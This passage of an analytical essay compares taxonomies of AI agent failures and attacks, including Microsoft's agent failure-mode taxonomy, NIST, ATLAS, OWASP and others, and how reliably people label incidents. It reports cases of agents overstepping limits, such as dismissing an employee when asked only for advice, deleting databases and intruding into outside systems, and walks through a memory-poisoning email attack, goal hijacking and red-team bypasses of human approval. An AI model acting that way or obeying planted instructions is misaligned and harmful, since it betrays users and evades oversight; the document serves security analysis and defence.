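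Excessive agency is harder to match to a security property. For example, a manager might ask an agent with full access to a company's personnel system for advice about an employee who is performing badly, and the agent might dismiss the employee without consulting anyone. Bryan and colleagues classify this as a security failure. Unlike the 2019 taxonomy, theirs does not record which property each failure mode compromises, but integrity is the best candidate here because the agent changed the employee's record although nobody entitled to dismiss the employee had decided to.

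Several of the safety scenarios involve the same kinds of loss, and none of the cases below needs an attacker. The third column shows how the CIA triad applies to the scenarios and is not part of the taxonomy.

| What the agent does | Failure mode | Apparent loss | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses an employee when asked for advice | Excessive agency | Integrity | Security |
| Shows a user classified data that has lost its label | Loss of data provenance | Confidentiality | Security |
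| Deletes a whole table when the user meant one record | Misinterpretation of instructions | Integrity, availability | Safety |
| Deletes old database entries to make room for new ones | Prioritisation leading to user safety issues | Integrity, availability | Safety |
| Emails a sensitive document to the wrong people after asking for approval without naming them | Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent | Confidentiality | Safety |

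The definition of security therefore does not explain why Bryan and colleagues put these modes where they did. The modes are hard to place because one failure can both lose data and harm people. Two yes-or-no questions would record both effects, but a grid with one cell per mode forces a choice between them. Galyardt and colleagues' criterion would at least settle how to classify the dismissal, because a company whose security policy requires a manager's approval could call it a violation.

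The taxonomy now distinguishes intent partly through its list of eight effects. One effect is "agent misalignment", in which an agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator did not want. Bryan and colleagues say this can happen benignly, through faults in data or models, or through an attack. This helps investigators, who can record what an agent did before finding out why. Another effect, "agent action abuse", requires an attacker, who uses the agent's abilities for a malicious task while its original purpose stays intact.

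The effects are less useful in practice than their definitions suggest. Misalignment is listed only under the six novel security failure modes, all of which are attacks. User harm and loss of trust are the only effects listed for the mode that includes an agent deleting old database entries, although that example looks like a clear case of benign misalignment. The 17 existing modes have no list of effects. Loss of knowledge is both an effect and, for organisations, a mode.

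Bryan and colleagues list XPIA, a method of attack, alongside incorrect permissions, a design fault. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, by contrast has separate dimensions for the source of a risk, the failure mode and the real-world harm. It defines a failure mode as the way a risk is realised in an agent's behaviour or output. An instruction hidden in an email would presumably be the source, sending private files to a stranger the failure mode, and the loss of privacy the harm.

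Even so, the 2025 taxonomy can describe some accidents that the 2019 one could not, such as the Claude models' intrusion into real companies' systems in 2026. "Insufficient isolation" fits this well because its definition covers an agent that interacts with systems beyond its intended scope, although the accompanying scenario involves an attacker. The taxonomy also lists a suitable effect, "impact outside intended environment".

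### The memory-poisoning case study

Bryan and colleagues tested one mode, memory poisoning, on an email assistant they built for the test. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could reply to a message, ignore it or notify the user. It had separate memories for facts, past events and procedures, and decided what to store and when to look something up. When it searched its memory, the software added the relevant entries to the model's input.

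The attack began with one email that looked like an ordinary work question. It caused the assistant to store a false rule about copying messages that concerned the company's internal code to an outside address. The researchers then sent 30 test emails, ten for each of the assistant's three possible actions. Only the ten that needed a reply concerned internal code.

The assistant forwarded private correspondence in four of the ten relevant cases. In the other six, it replied without checking its memory. The researchers then changed its standing instructions to encourage it to check its memory before replying, and the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. A developer might make the same change for good reasons, since an assistant that forgets earlier conversations is not very helpful.

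The figures are rough. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 74%. Bryan and colleagues do not give the number of trials behind the second figure. If it means at least nine of the same ten emails, a gap as large as four versus nine would arise by chance about 6% of the time, by a standard exact test. The mechanism is stronger evidence. The researchers could see that the assistant had skipped its memory in every failed case, and the attack worked more often once the assistant stopped skipping it.

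The poisoning had no noticeable effect on the other emails, so a user checking whether the assistant still worked would probably have found nothing wrong. In this respect the attack resembles a backdoor triggered by the email's subject, except that the hidden behaviour is in the memory and not in the model's parameters. The attack fits two of the taxonomy's modes, because it enters by XPIA and persists by memory poisoning. Bryan and colleagues propose requiring outside approval for memory changes and checking stored entries before the agent uses them, but they report no test of either defence.

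The success rates probably don't apply to newer models. In later experiments with a simulated marketplace, Microsoft found that GPT-4o and other smaller models were significantly vulnerable to prompt injection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to the same attacks. But Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) still calls safe memory one of the most consequential challenges in AI. In its hypothetical example, an assistant reads a document containing hidden instructions and acts on them only days later, in an unrelated conversation. A test that ends when the assistant finishes reading the document would miss this attack.

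### Seven new modes in version 2

Microsoft gives four reasons for revising the taxonomy after a year:

- Open-source agents spread quickly. OpenClaw, released in January 2026, soon had more than 336,000 stars on GitHub, where users mark software they like. An audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the usual way to connect models to outside tools. In 2025, 99 CVE records appeared for software that uses it.
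- Agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person does, moved from research into products.
- The red team had spent twelve months attacking deployed agents.

The 99 records are weaker evidence for the new categories than they first appear. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis* describes a study of these MCP-related records from 2025 by Arve Kjoelen, formerly head of information security at McAfee. Kjoelen traced roughly 60% of them to command injection, an old weakness in which a program builds a command from outside input without making that input safe. The flaws were more severe on average than those in other AI software, but most did not depend on a model misreading natural language, and ordinary secure programming would have prevented many of them.

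Version 2 adds seven failure modes. Microsoft compares goal hijacking and MCP abuse with modes in version 1 and says the visual attack has no meaningful precedent there. The other comparisons in the last column are based on the definitions.

| New mode | What happens | Closest mode in version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, prompt template or other outside component contains natural-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Function compromise |
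| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent's final goal | Agent compromise |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions it lacks, and the agent coordinating the work does not check | Agent impersonation |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Something on a screen looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for the agent | None, according to Microsoft |
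| Session context contamination | An attacker introduces information early in a long session that biases the agent's later steps | Memory poisoning |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust that an agent places in connected tools and servers, for instance by altering a tool's description | Function compromise |
| Capability and architecture disclosure | The agent reveals how it works, such as its tools, its hidden instructions or its rules for requesting approval | None |

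Microsoft separated goal hijacking from agent compromise because the older category did not clearly distinguish how an attacker gets control from what the attacker wants. If a user asks an agent to choose a supplier, and a web page contains a made-up requirement that only one company can meet, the agent may still search, compare and report as it should while working towards that company's goal. Nobody has fully taken over the agent, so "compromise" is a poor description. OWASP had already put goal hijack first in its list for agents.

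The distinction between method and aim is useful, but Microsoft applied it by adding another item to the list. If it had put the attacker's aim on a separate axis, analysts could have recorded both method and aim for every attack. Goal hijacking also comes close to what version 1 called agent misalignment, at least when an attacker causes it, so something classed as an effect in 2025 had partly become a failure mode by 2026.

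The other new modes also describe different kinds of things. Supply chain compromise is a route into the system, computer use is a kind of interface, MCP is a protocol, and disclosure is a result. A malicious tool description on an MCP server fits both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse, and also goal hijacking if it redirects the agent's goal. Microsoft's claim that the visual attack is unprecedented is also doubtful, because Version 1 defined XPIA to cover any data source an agent takes in, which would include a screenshot.

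These overlaps matter less to an engineer, because several of the categories suggest different defences. Microsoft recommends guarding against supply chain compromise by keeping an inventory of every plugin, server and tool description, and fixing the version of each so that nobody can change it unnoticed. It recommends cryptographic proof of each agent's identity to guard against trust escalation. Developers can guard against session contamination by keeping trusted instructions apart from retrieved content and recording where each piece of an agent's context came from.

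### What the red team found, and how often

Microsoft reports that its red team defeated human approval steps more often than any other control. It also reports that the most reliable way to compromise an agent was cross-domain prompt injection (XPIA), in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads. The red team frequently combined XPIA with memory poisoning, and a single successful injection was enough to affect an agent's later sessions.

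Session context contamination was highly effective. It was also hard to detect, because no single step looked suspicious and most of the systems could not analyse a whole session.

The findings also changed Microsoft's view of what happens when an AI system reveals its hidden instructions. For a chatbot, the damage is mostly embarrassment. An agent's instructions may also describe its tools and safeguards, so revealing them can turn a black-box attack into a white-box one. Many of the red team's most damaging attacks depended on such details, which the testers often got just by asking the agent.

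Microsoft says the tests confirmed some of version 1's predictions and falsified others, but it does not say which. *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (Lemos, 2025) allows a partial check. In it, Pete Bryan, who led the work on version 1, named four problems as more immediate: agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, human-in-the-loop bypass and memory poisoning. The last three are prominent in the 2026 findings, so his forecast was mostly right. The findings do not name agent compromise or the other five novel security modes, so the red team apparently exploited other failures more than those version 1 considered unique to agents.

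If testers never manage to impersonate an agent, the attack may still be possible in a system they did not test, so their results would not falsify agent impersonation as a category. Tests can falsify predictions about how common or serious a failure will be, but version 1 of Microsoft's taxonomy contained few that were precise enough. Microsoft's announcement does not mention removing any failure modes.

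The announcement gives no counts either, only phrases such as "very high frequency". It does not state how many systems the red team tested, how many had human approval steps, or how often the testers tried each attack. Getting past human approval in nine systems would be alarming if only ten had it, but much less so if ninety did. A method may also rank highest simply because testers try it first. The same team had been more open before. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, a paper from January 2025 covered 80 operations on 100 products since 2021, of which 45% were applications and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots.

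Red-team results are better evidence than a vote in one respect, because the testers attacked deployed systems and some attacks worked from beginning to end. These failures can therefore happen outside a laboratory. However, the results do not measure how often criminals cause them, and one company's engagements may not represent agents in general. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for monitoring and restricting agents, though this is no reason to think the findings are wrong.

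Red teams imitate attackers, so they are likely to find attacks. All seven new modes are ways for an attacker to exploit an agent, although an agent could also disclose its design to a curious user. The new modes largely leave out accidents. In October 2026, Microsoft's head of security, Hayete Gallot, warned that agents may misbehave and collude with one another "without needing to be compromised", according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. None of the new modes describes this, and the closest existing mode is probably excessive agency, from version 1.

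The tests also do not establish that different people would classify the same failure in the same way. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in the interaction between people and agents, reports agreement between raters for each of its 12 modes. Cohen's kappa was 0.80 for failures that go undetected and 0.91 for failures of intervention or handoff. Bryan and colleagues report no such test for their 27 modes, and Microsoft's announcement of version 2 mentions none for the seven modes added in that version.

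## Attempts to translate between taxonomies and unify them

Microsoft, NIST, MITRE and OWASP have all classified many of the same attacks, often under different names. An analyst whose incident report and database use different taxonomies needs a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of the other. Many categories have several counterparts or none, so the choice of taxonomy matters because labels can't always be converted directly.

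### The Japanese crosswalk

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, groups known attacks into eleven types and matches them to NIST's 2025 taxonomy and MITRE's ATLAS. The table shows the number of matches.

| Attack type | What the attacker does | NIST identifiers | ATLAS techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Rebuilds a model by querying it | 1 | 1 |
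| Training-data information gathering | Infers or recovers facts about the training data | 4 | 4 |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with the model or its training program | 3 | Several |
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the training data | 5 | Several |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model gets it wrong | 2 | 3 |
| Energy-latency | Submits inputs that waste computation | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt stealing | Works out someone's prompt from the output, such as an image | 1 | None |
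| Prompt injection | Writes text that the model treats as an instruction | 6 | 4 |
| Code injection | Hides malicious code in a model that others download | None | 2 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Retrains a model to remove its safeguards or leak data | None | None |
| Rowhammer | Flips bits in the computer's memory | 1 | None |

The multiple matches arise mainly because NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's objective. Model poisoning has one identifier as an attack on availability, another as an attack on integrity, and a third as a supply-chain attack. Kiribuchi and colleagues also point out that "indirect prompt injection" (NISTAML.015) and "misaligned outputs" (NISTAML.027) describe identical attacks with different objectives. Any of NIST's six identifiers can easily be converted to the Japanese "prompt injection", but converting back requires knowing the attacker's objective, which the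 Japanese label does not record.

A single match can also mislead, and the problem is harder to notice than a blank cell. The crosswalk pairs Rowhammer with NIST's model extraction, which is right if the attacker uses the memory fault to copy a model. But Kiribuchi and colleagues also list model malfunction among Rowhammer's effects, and causing a malfunction does not extract a model. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares governance frameworks rather than lists of attacks, warns that a mapping can "silently" fail in this way when the items it matches are not equivalent.

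Crosswalks also go out of date when either taxonomy changes. MITRE has expanded ATLAS considerably since 2025, so it may have filled some of the blanks in the ATLAS column.

To avoid the duplication, Kiribuchi and colleagues sort attacks by technical method alone. For example, they use "prompt injection" rather than "jailbreak" because "jailbreak" describes the result, a model that ignores its safeguards. They put results in a separate list of eleven impacts, such as model leakage and wasted computation, and link each attack to the impacts it can have. Landwehr and colleagues did something similar in 1994, when they put different properties of a flaw on different axes.

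Sorting attacks by method loses some useful distinctions. A user who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to pick a lock and a stranger who plants instructions in someone else's email both use prompt injection. A developer can deal with the user partly by filtering requests, but that doesn't work on the stranger, who never makes a request. Knowing the method also doesn't narrow down the damage much, since prompt injection is linked to six of the eleven impacts.

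The list of impacts makes up for this only if its links to attacks are complete. Kiribuchi and colleagues provide a lookup table for people who know the impact and want to find the attack. An investigator who looked up leaked training data would find only information gathering, although another table in the same guide also links that leak to model poisoning, data poisoning and adversarial fine-tuning.

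Not all of the eleven types are methods, either. Training-data information gathering is defined by what the attacker learns, and covers techniques as different as training imitation models and getting a chatbot to reproduce memorised text. Kiribuchi and colleagues say they kept some familiar names that do not describe a method, because no established alternative existed.

IBM kept the existing taxonomies and recorded the links between them. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) describes a knowledge graph, a database of connected entries, that holds IBM's own list of risks alongside those of OWASP, NIST and others, with mappings in a standard format. This lets groups keep their own taxonomies, but someone still has to decide which risks in one correspond to those in another.

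### One attack under seven schemes

Those decisions can be hard. Suppose a stranger emails someone who uses an AI assistant to manage their mail. The assistant reads the email and stores a false instruction from it to copy messages on a certain subject to an outside address. Days later, the user asks for help with a reply on that subject, and the assistant forwards the private correspondence to the stranger. Microsoft's red team tested an attack much like this one.

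The classifications below follow from each scheme's definitions or category names. None of the organisations has published an official classification of this example.

| Scheme | Best match | Reason | Another defensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 taxonomy | Reprogramming, an intentional failure | A crafted input makes the system do a task its creator did not intend | Poisoning, if the assistant's memory counts as training data |
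| NIST, 2025 | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | The attacker controls something the model reads but is not its user | Compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039), because the attacker exploits access to the mailbox |
| ATLAS | Prompt injection, then AI agent context poisoning, then data theft through the agent's tools | ATLAS records an attack as a series of steps | RAG poisoning as the middle step, because the software retrieves the false rule from a store |
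| OWASP list for LLM applications, 2026 | Prompt injection | This is how the attacker gains influence | Sensitive information disclosure, which is the result |
| OWASP list for agents | Memory and context poisoning | The false rule stays in the agent's memory | Agent goal hijack, because the agent now works for the stranger |
| CWE | CWE-1427 | The software lets outside text reach the model as if it were an instruction | CWE-77, command injection |
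| Microsoft's agent taxonomy | Memory poisoning | The agent stores planted content and later acts on it | Indirect prompt injection (XPIA) |

This kind of attack is hardest to classify under the 2019 taxonomy. The first division is easy to apply because there is clearly an adversary, but none of the eleven intentional modes was written for such an attack. The victim mainly loses confidentiality, which the entries for reprogramming and poisoning do not mention.

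NIST's two identifiers for the attack put it in different categories. The 01 in NISTAML.015 stands for availability, although the assistant keeps working normally throughout the attack, while the 03 in NISTAML.039 stands for privacy. The number of attacks counted under each prefix therefore depends on which identifier the analyst chooses.

ATLAS handles the case best because an analyst can record all three steps rather than pick one. The middle step is still hard to classify. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. An assistant's memory can work the same way, so whether the attacker poisoned a memory or a document store may depend on what the developer called it.

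OWASP's list for LLM applications nearly included a closer match. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, report that "persistent memory poisoning" was one of 20 candidates for the 2026 edition. It ranked fourth in a vote of about 29 practitioners but sixteenth in the incident records, and OWASP left it out of the published ten. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the project, think the threat is too new to have left many public records. An analyst using this list therefore has to put the attack in a broader category, for reasons that have little to do with the attack itself.

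CWE describes a different level of the system from the other schemes. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) compared CWE and OWASP labels on 100 security advisories for open-source software connected with language models. One advisory concerns spacy-llm, a library in which an attacker could run code through a prompt template. The advisory's label, CWE-94, correctly identifies a code injection flaw but does not show that the attack passes through a prompt. OWASP's categories describe the exposure through the prompt but not the faulty code.

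Shifat and colleagues found no fixed translation between CWE labels and OWASP categories. Advisories in OWASP's supply chain category had many different CWE labels, while those in excessive agency and prompt injection mostly involved injection flaws. 37% of the advisories fit more than one OWASP category. They conclude that people need both labels, because a developer has to repair the code and also know how the model exposes it.

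Analysts may choose CWE's older classes out of habit. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), four conventional classes of injection and code execution account for 65.9% of the vulnerabilities with a language model in the loop. CWE-77 is one of the four, but it concerns special elements, such as a semicolon that starts a second command. The planted email contains only ordinary English, so CWE-1427 fits it better.

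These second answers are not mistakes. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026), an audit of the weakness labels in the US government's vulnerability database, distinguishes among disagreements caused by overlapping categories, labels that are imprecise but defensible, and labels that contradict the evidence. Calling the email attack "membership inference" would contradict the evidence, since nobody learned anything about the training data. The second answers in the table all fall into the first two groups, so better training for analysts would not remove them.

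### Two proposals for a single scheme

If translation is unreliable, everyone could instead adopt one larger scheme. Cisco proposed one in December 2025, in the report where it rated its own framework above ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists. Chang and colleagues call it the most comprehensive taxonomy of AI threats to date.

The framework has four levels. The first lists 19 objectives, which are the attacker's goals. The second lists 40 techniques for achieving those goals, and the third lists 112 subtechniques, which are variants of the techniques. The fourth level, procedures, consists of the exact steps and tools an attacker uses. Cisco does not try to list these because they change too quickly. Separate lists cover 25 kinds of harmful content, 14 threats to software that uses the Model Context Protocol, and 22 threats to the supply chain. Cisco maps the last two lists to the main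 framework.

Chang and colleagues assign each technique to one objective but acknowledge that many serve several. They file "detection evasion" under supply chain compromise, for example, but say it helps with nearly all the other objectives. The planted email would have at least three entries: indirect prompt injection under "goal hijacking", memory injection under "persistence", and data exfiltration through agent tools under "data privacy violations". Anyone classifying the attack would still have to choose between these categories, even though they are all in one document.

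The objectives also include things that are not goals. "Jailbreak" is both an objective and the only technique listed under it. "Multi-modal / cross-modal risks" describes a type of input. Chang and colleagues define objectives as the motives behind adversarial activity, but hallucinations, which need no attacker, appear under an objective for harmful, misleading or inaccurate content. Cisco wanted to cover safety and security together, and it put accidents like these in a structure built for attacks.

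A more practical problem is that some codes have two meanings. AITech-1.3 is "multi-agent prompt injection" in the main text but "goal manipulation" in the appendix. OB-005 is "system manipulation" in the main text but "persistence" in the appendix. Chang and colleagues cite OB-005 as relevant to the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so a company using the appendix to prepare for the law would look under the wrong objective.

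Cisco reports no test in which people used the framework to classify cases. Its evidence is the comparison with rival schemes, and its own staff did the scoring. Cisco also sells security products for AI systems and would benefit if customers organised their defences around its categories. This doesn't make the categories wrong, but it is a reason for an outside test.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) proposes a smaller scheme for a different audience. Huwyler, who teaches compliance and risk management at IE, a Spanish university, wants engineers, lawyers and finance directors to be able to discuss the same threat. The taxonomy groups 53 sub-threats into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and IP threat.

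Each domain maps to types of loss, namely confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal costs and reputation. A company estimates how often a threat will occur and how much each occurrence will cost, then runs thousands of random simulations to see how large its yearly losses might be. Because the method measures losses, it covers both accidents and attacks. A chatbot that invents a refund policy can cost the company as much as one that an attacker tricks into promising refunds.

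To test the scheme, Huwyler classified 133 incidents reported to the AI Incident Database between May and November 2025, and all of them fitted one of its domains. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply chain for seven. This is evidence that the domains are exhaustive, at least for publicly reported incidents, though any taxonomy with broad enough categories can reach 100%. It doesn't show whether the domains are mutually exclusive or whether the classification is repeatable. Huwyler, the sole author, reports no second person classifying the incidents.

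The domains overlap. Extraction appears in the adversarial domain as "oracle/extraction attacks" and among IP threats as "model extraction/theft". Similarly, a tainted open-source model counts as poisoning, while a compromised pre-trained model counts as a supply chain threat. In a financial model, a company that entered the same threat in two domains would set aside money for it twice.

### Categories in law and standards

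Legislators have had to choose categories without waiting for agreement. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against five things:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data;
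- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The list is an untidy taxonomy because its first three items are methods, the fourth is a result and the fifth is not an attack. It does not name prompt injection, though the planted email could count as an input designed to make the model err or as a confidentiality attack. This overlap matters little here, because a provider must deal with the email attack under either heading.

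The phrase "unauthorised third parties" reopens the dispute over access, because it fits a stranger who sends a planted email better than it fits a patient who uploads their own altered X-ray to an app they are allowed to use.

Standards bodies are working on more detailed vocabularies. ISO/IEC 27090, international guidance on security threats to AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024; since revised) presents a scheme for reporting incidents. Its authors include staff of Microsoft, IBM and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. They write that the European standards body ETSI chose the scheme in late 2025 as the basis for a standard on exchanging security information. The paper is inconsistent about how settled this is. The abstract calls the scheme an established industry standard, but a later passage discusses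 what could happen "if" ETSI accepts it.

The scheme is closer to a form than to a list of attacks. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed twelve experts about what a report should contain, and separated the vulnerability from the incident because one vulnerability can lead to many incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. The form has fields for the exact version of the model, the origin of its data and code, the defences in place, the harm, and the affected part of the CIA triad. The researchers used an existing classification for the type of attack in their tests, but say that any other would do. ETSI could therefore standardise the report without settling the dispute over categories.

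Intent remains a difficulty even here. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident by its effects, as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability that leads to harm, which includes accidental leaks. Yet they also say that people filing a report should record the attacker's malicious intent to confirm that the event was a security incident. Those people often won't know the attacker's intent. Some early reviewers had complained that the form was bureaucratic and that it asked for information reporters might not have.

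The scheme does not yet cover agents, so the planted email would be hard to report in full. In early 2026 its authors were collecting advice from another 20 experts on extending it to agents.

### How often people choose the same label

Arguments about overlapping categories would matter less if people still agreed on which label to choose. Shifat and colleagues, Bieringer and colleagues, and Lambros and Wilson all measured such agreement to some extent on AI security cases. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) did the same, using two language models to label incidents involving agents.

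| Study | Cases | Who labelled them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 advisories, by OWASP's 2025 LLM categories | Two of the authors | Cohen's kappa 0.76, Gwet's AC1 0.95 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 5 AI security incidents | Three of the authors | Mean Jaccard index 0.71 |
| *Replication of Agentic Security Events* | 252 agent security incidents | Two language models | Cohen's kappa 0.65 for a yes-or-no label on the agent's decision |
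| Lambros and Wilson | 46 agent incidents from another OWASP project | Language models, compared with existing labels | 26% of the labels reproduced |

If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two people decide whether each of 100 advisories concerns a rare category. Both say yes to four and no to 92, and they disagree about the other four, with each saying yes to two. They agree on 96%, but each says no 94% of the time, so they would agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or about 88.7%, by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.65.

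Gwet's AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which stays low when one answer is rare. In this example the estimate is about 11%, and AC1 is 0.95. The gap between Shifat and colleagues' two figures probably has a similar cause, because most advisories fall outside most of the ten categories. Their kappa of 0.76 is the more cautious figure and still indicates substantial agreement.

The Jaccard index divides the number of tags that two people both used by the number that either used. A mean of 0.71 indicates that, on average, two coders shared about seven in ten of the tags that either used. The index doesn't correct for chance agreement, and five incidents is a very small sample. The coders disagreed most about harm, a subject that two of them knew much less about than the third. ChatGPT agreed less with the human coders, at about 0.55.

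These figures are better than Bishop and Bailey's objection might suggest, but the conditions were favourable. In the two human studies, the labellers were authors who had helped write the instructions or the taxonomy, whereas an incident responder at another company would have only the published definitions.

The results from language models are worse. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, the two models disagreed on at least one label for 134 incidents, more than half of the total, and a third model had to break the ties. They disagreed even though both had the same guide, which included a rule to choose the cause closest to the agent's decision when two causes fit.

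In Lambros and Wilson's study, three models sorted the incident records into the 20 candidate categories, and a human reviewer checked a sample. The models were right about 93% of the time when they chose prompt injection or supply chain, but only 31% of the time when they chose hidden context exposure. Those errors often occurred because an attacker had exposed an application's hidden instructions to prepare an injection, so the incident involved both exposure and injection. The models were right 13% of the time when they chose vector and embedding weaknesses, which they confused with data poisoning.

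Better models might improve these figures, but some of the confusion comes from the categories. Lambros and Wilson give the example of a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation. It fits three of their candidates, since the content is misleading, someone made it as a weapon, and it uses video. Human reviewers also found such cases hard to separate. (Their paper reports a kappa of 0.20 as well, but this compares the experts' ranking of risks with a ranking based on incidents, and does not measure how consistently anyone labels.)

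In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) had a second person review all 487 records in their catalogue of agent failures. They did not report an agreement statistic because they decided it would be misleading when the reviewer could see the first person's labels.

There is more evidence on ordinary agent failures, which involve no attacker. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently classified 536 failures. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two people, was 0.57 for the exact set of categories, and all three agreed on 280 cases. They agreed more often on where the failure occurred, with all three picking the same step in 396 cases. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 for the names of failures, but these measure agreement between a person and a language model. It's unclear whether attacks are easier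 or harder to classify than these failures.

None of these studies tests the 2019 taxonomy, NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS. None has the same people classify the same attacks under several schemes either. Doing so would show whether some schemes are more repeatable than others and whether a crosswalk gives the same classification an analyst would reach directly.

### Whether one taxonomy is needed

The best argument for a single taxonomy is that some jobs involve adding up or comparing other people's reports. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. If one company reports the planted email as prompt injection and another as a data leak, a regulator can't tell that both have the same problem. Insurers also need stable definitions, because the category of an event may determine whether a policy covers it.

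Shared labels can also reveal gaps in testing. Kumar and colleagues found such gaps when they labelled InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, with the same scheme as their catalogue of real disclosures. The tests covered only three of the catalogue's twelve attack surfaces, and in every test an attacker triggered the failure. The catalogue, however, contained 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as the coding agent that deleted a production database. A developer whose agent passed every test would have learned nothing about such failures.

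Some writers who think the field has already converged still rely on several catalogs. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which matches AI threats to insurance cover, refers to "a small set of authoritative threat catalogs", and its set includes three OWASP projects as well as ATLAS. It also includes the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for a system that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The trifecta is a set of conditions rather than a taxonomy, much like the primitive conditions that Bishop proposed in 1999. The mail assistant meets all three of Willison's conditions, and removing any of them would stop the planted email from leaking messages, whatever an analyst calls the attack.

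The opposing view is that a taxonomy should be designed for its intended use. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues take this view furthest in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026). Their system, AdaMAST, reads the records of an agent's runs and writes a taxonomy of failures for that agent alone. They avoid saying that it "infers" the taxonomy because that would suggest "a hidden ground-truth taxonomy waiting to be recovered", which they believe does not exist.

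AdaMAST fixes only three broad headings: failures of the whole system, of a particular role within it, and of knowledge about the task. Language models propose specific failure codes under each heading and remove duplicates. Four models then label new runs independently. If their average agreement, measured by kappa, is below 0.75, AdaMAST merges, adds or renames codes and repeats the test. Cemri and colleagues note that this process makes a taxonomy consistent but not necessarily correct. The agreement threshold is still a stricter requirement than Microsoft, Cisco or Huwyler reports for their schemes.

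Cemri and colleagues compared the taxonomies for six kinds of task and found a mean Jaccard index of 0.14, roughly the overlap between two lists of 20 codes each that share five. On separate runs that software engineers had already labelled, models using AdaMAST's codes agreed with the engineers more closely (kappa 0.68) than models using a taxonomy written by hand for those runs (0.52).

The practical advantage of a tailored taxonomy was smaller. Cemri and colleagues gave a coding agent a list of failures to check its work against. The agent solved 35 of 50 problems with AdaMAST's tailored list and 34 with a fixed list of 14 general failures. Without either list or any prompt to reflect, it solved 25. Most of the benefit in this test came from having any reasonable list. On another coding agent, the tailored list did somewhat better, at 70.7% against 67.3%.

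All of this concerns agents that fail at mathematics, programming and similar tasks, rather than attacks. AdaMAST learns its categories from failures that have already occurred, but an attacker can look for new ones. Barreno and colleagues' 2006 grid, by contrast, had a place for attacks on a model's speed years before researchers developed many of them. A taxonomy fitted to one company's agent would also be of little use to a regulator comparing that company with others.

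The overlap between the six taxonomies was 0.14 for specific codes, but rose to 0.50 when Cemri and colleagues grouped the codes into broad families. Different systems may therefore share many general kinds of failure even if they share few specific ones, so a common taxonomy is more plausible for a regulator's annual totals than for an engineer's list of things to fix.
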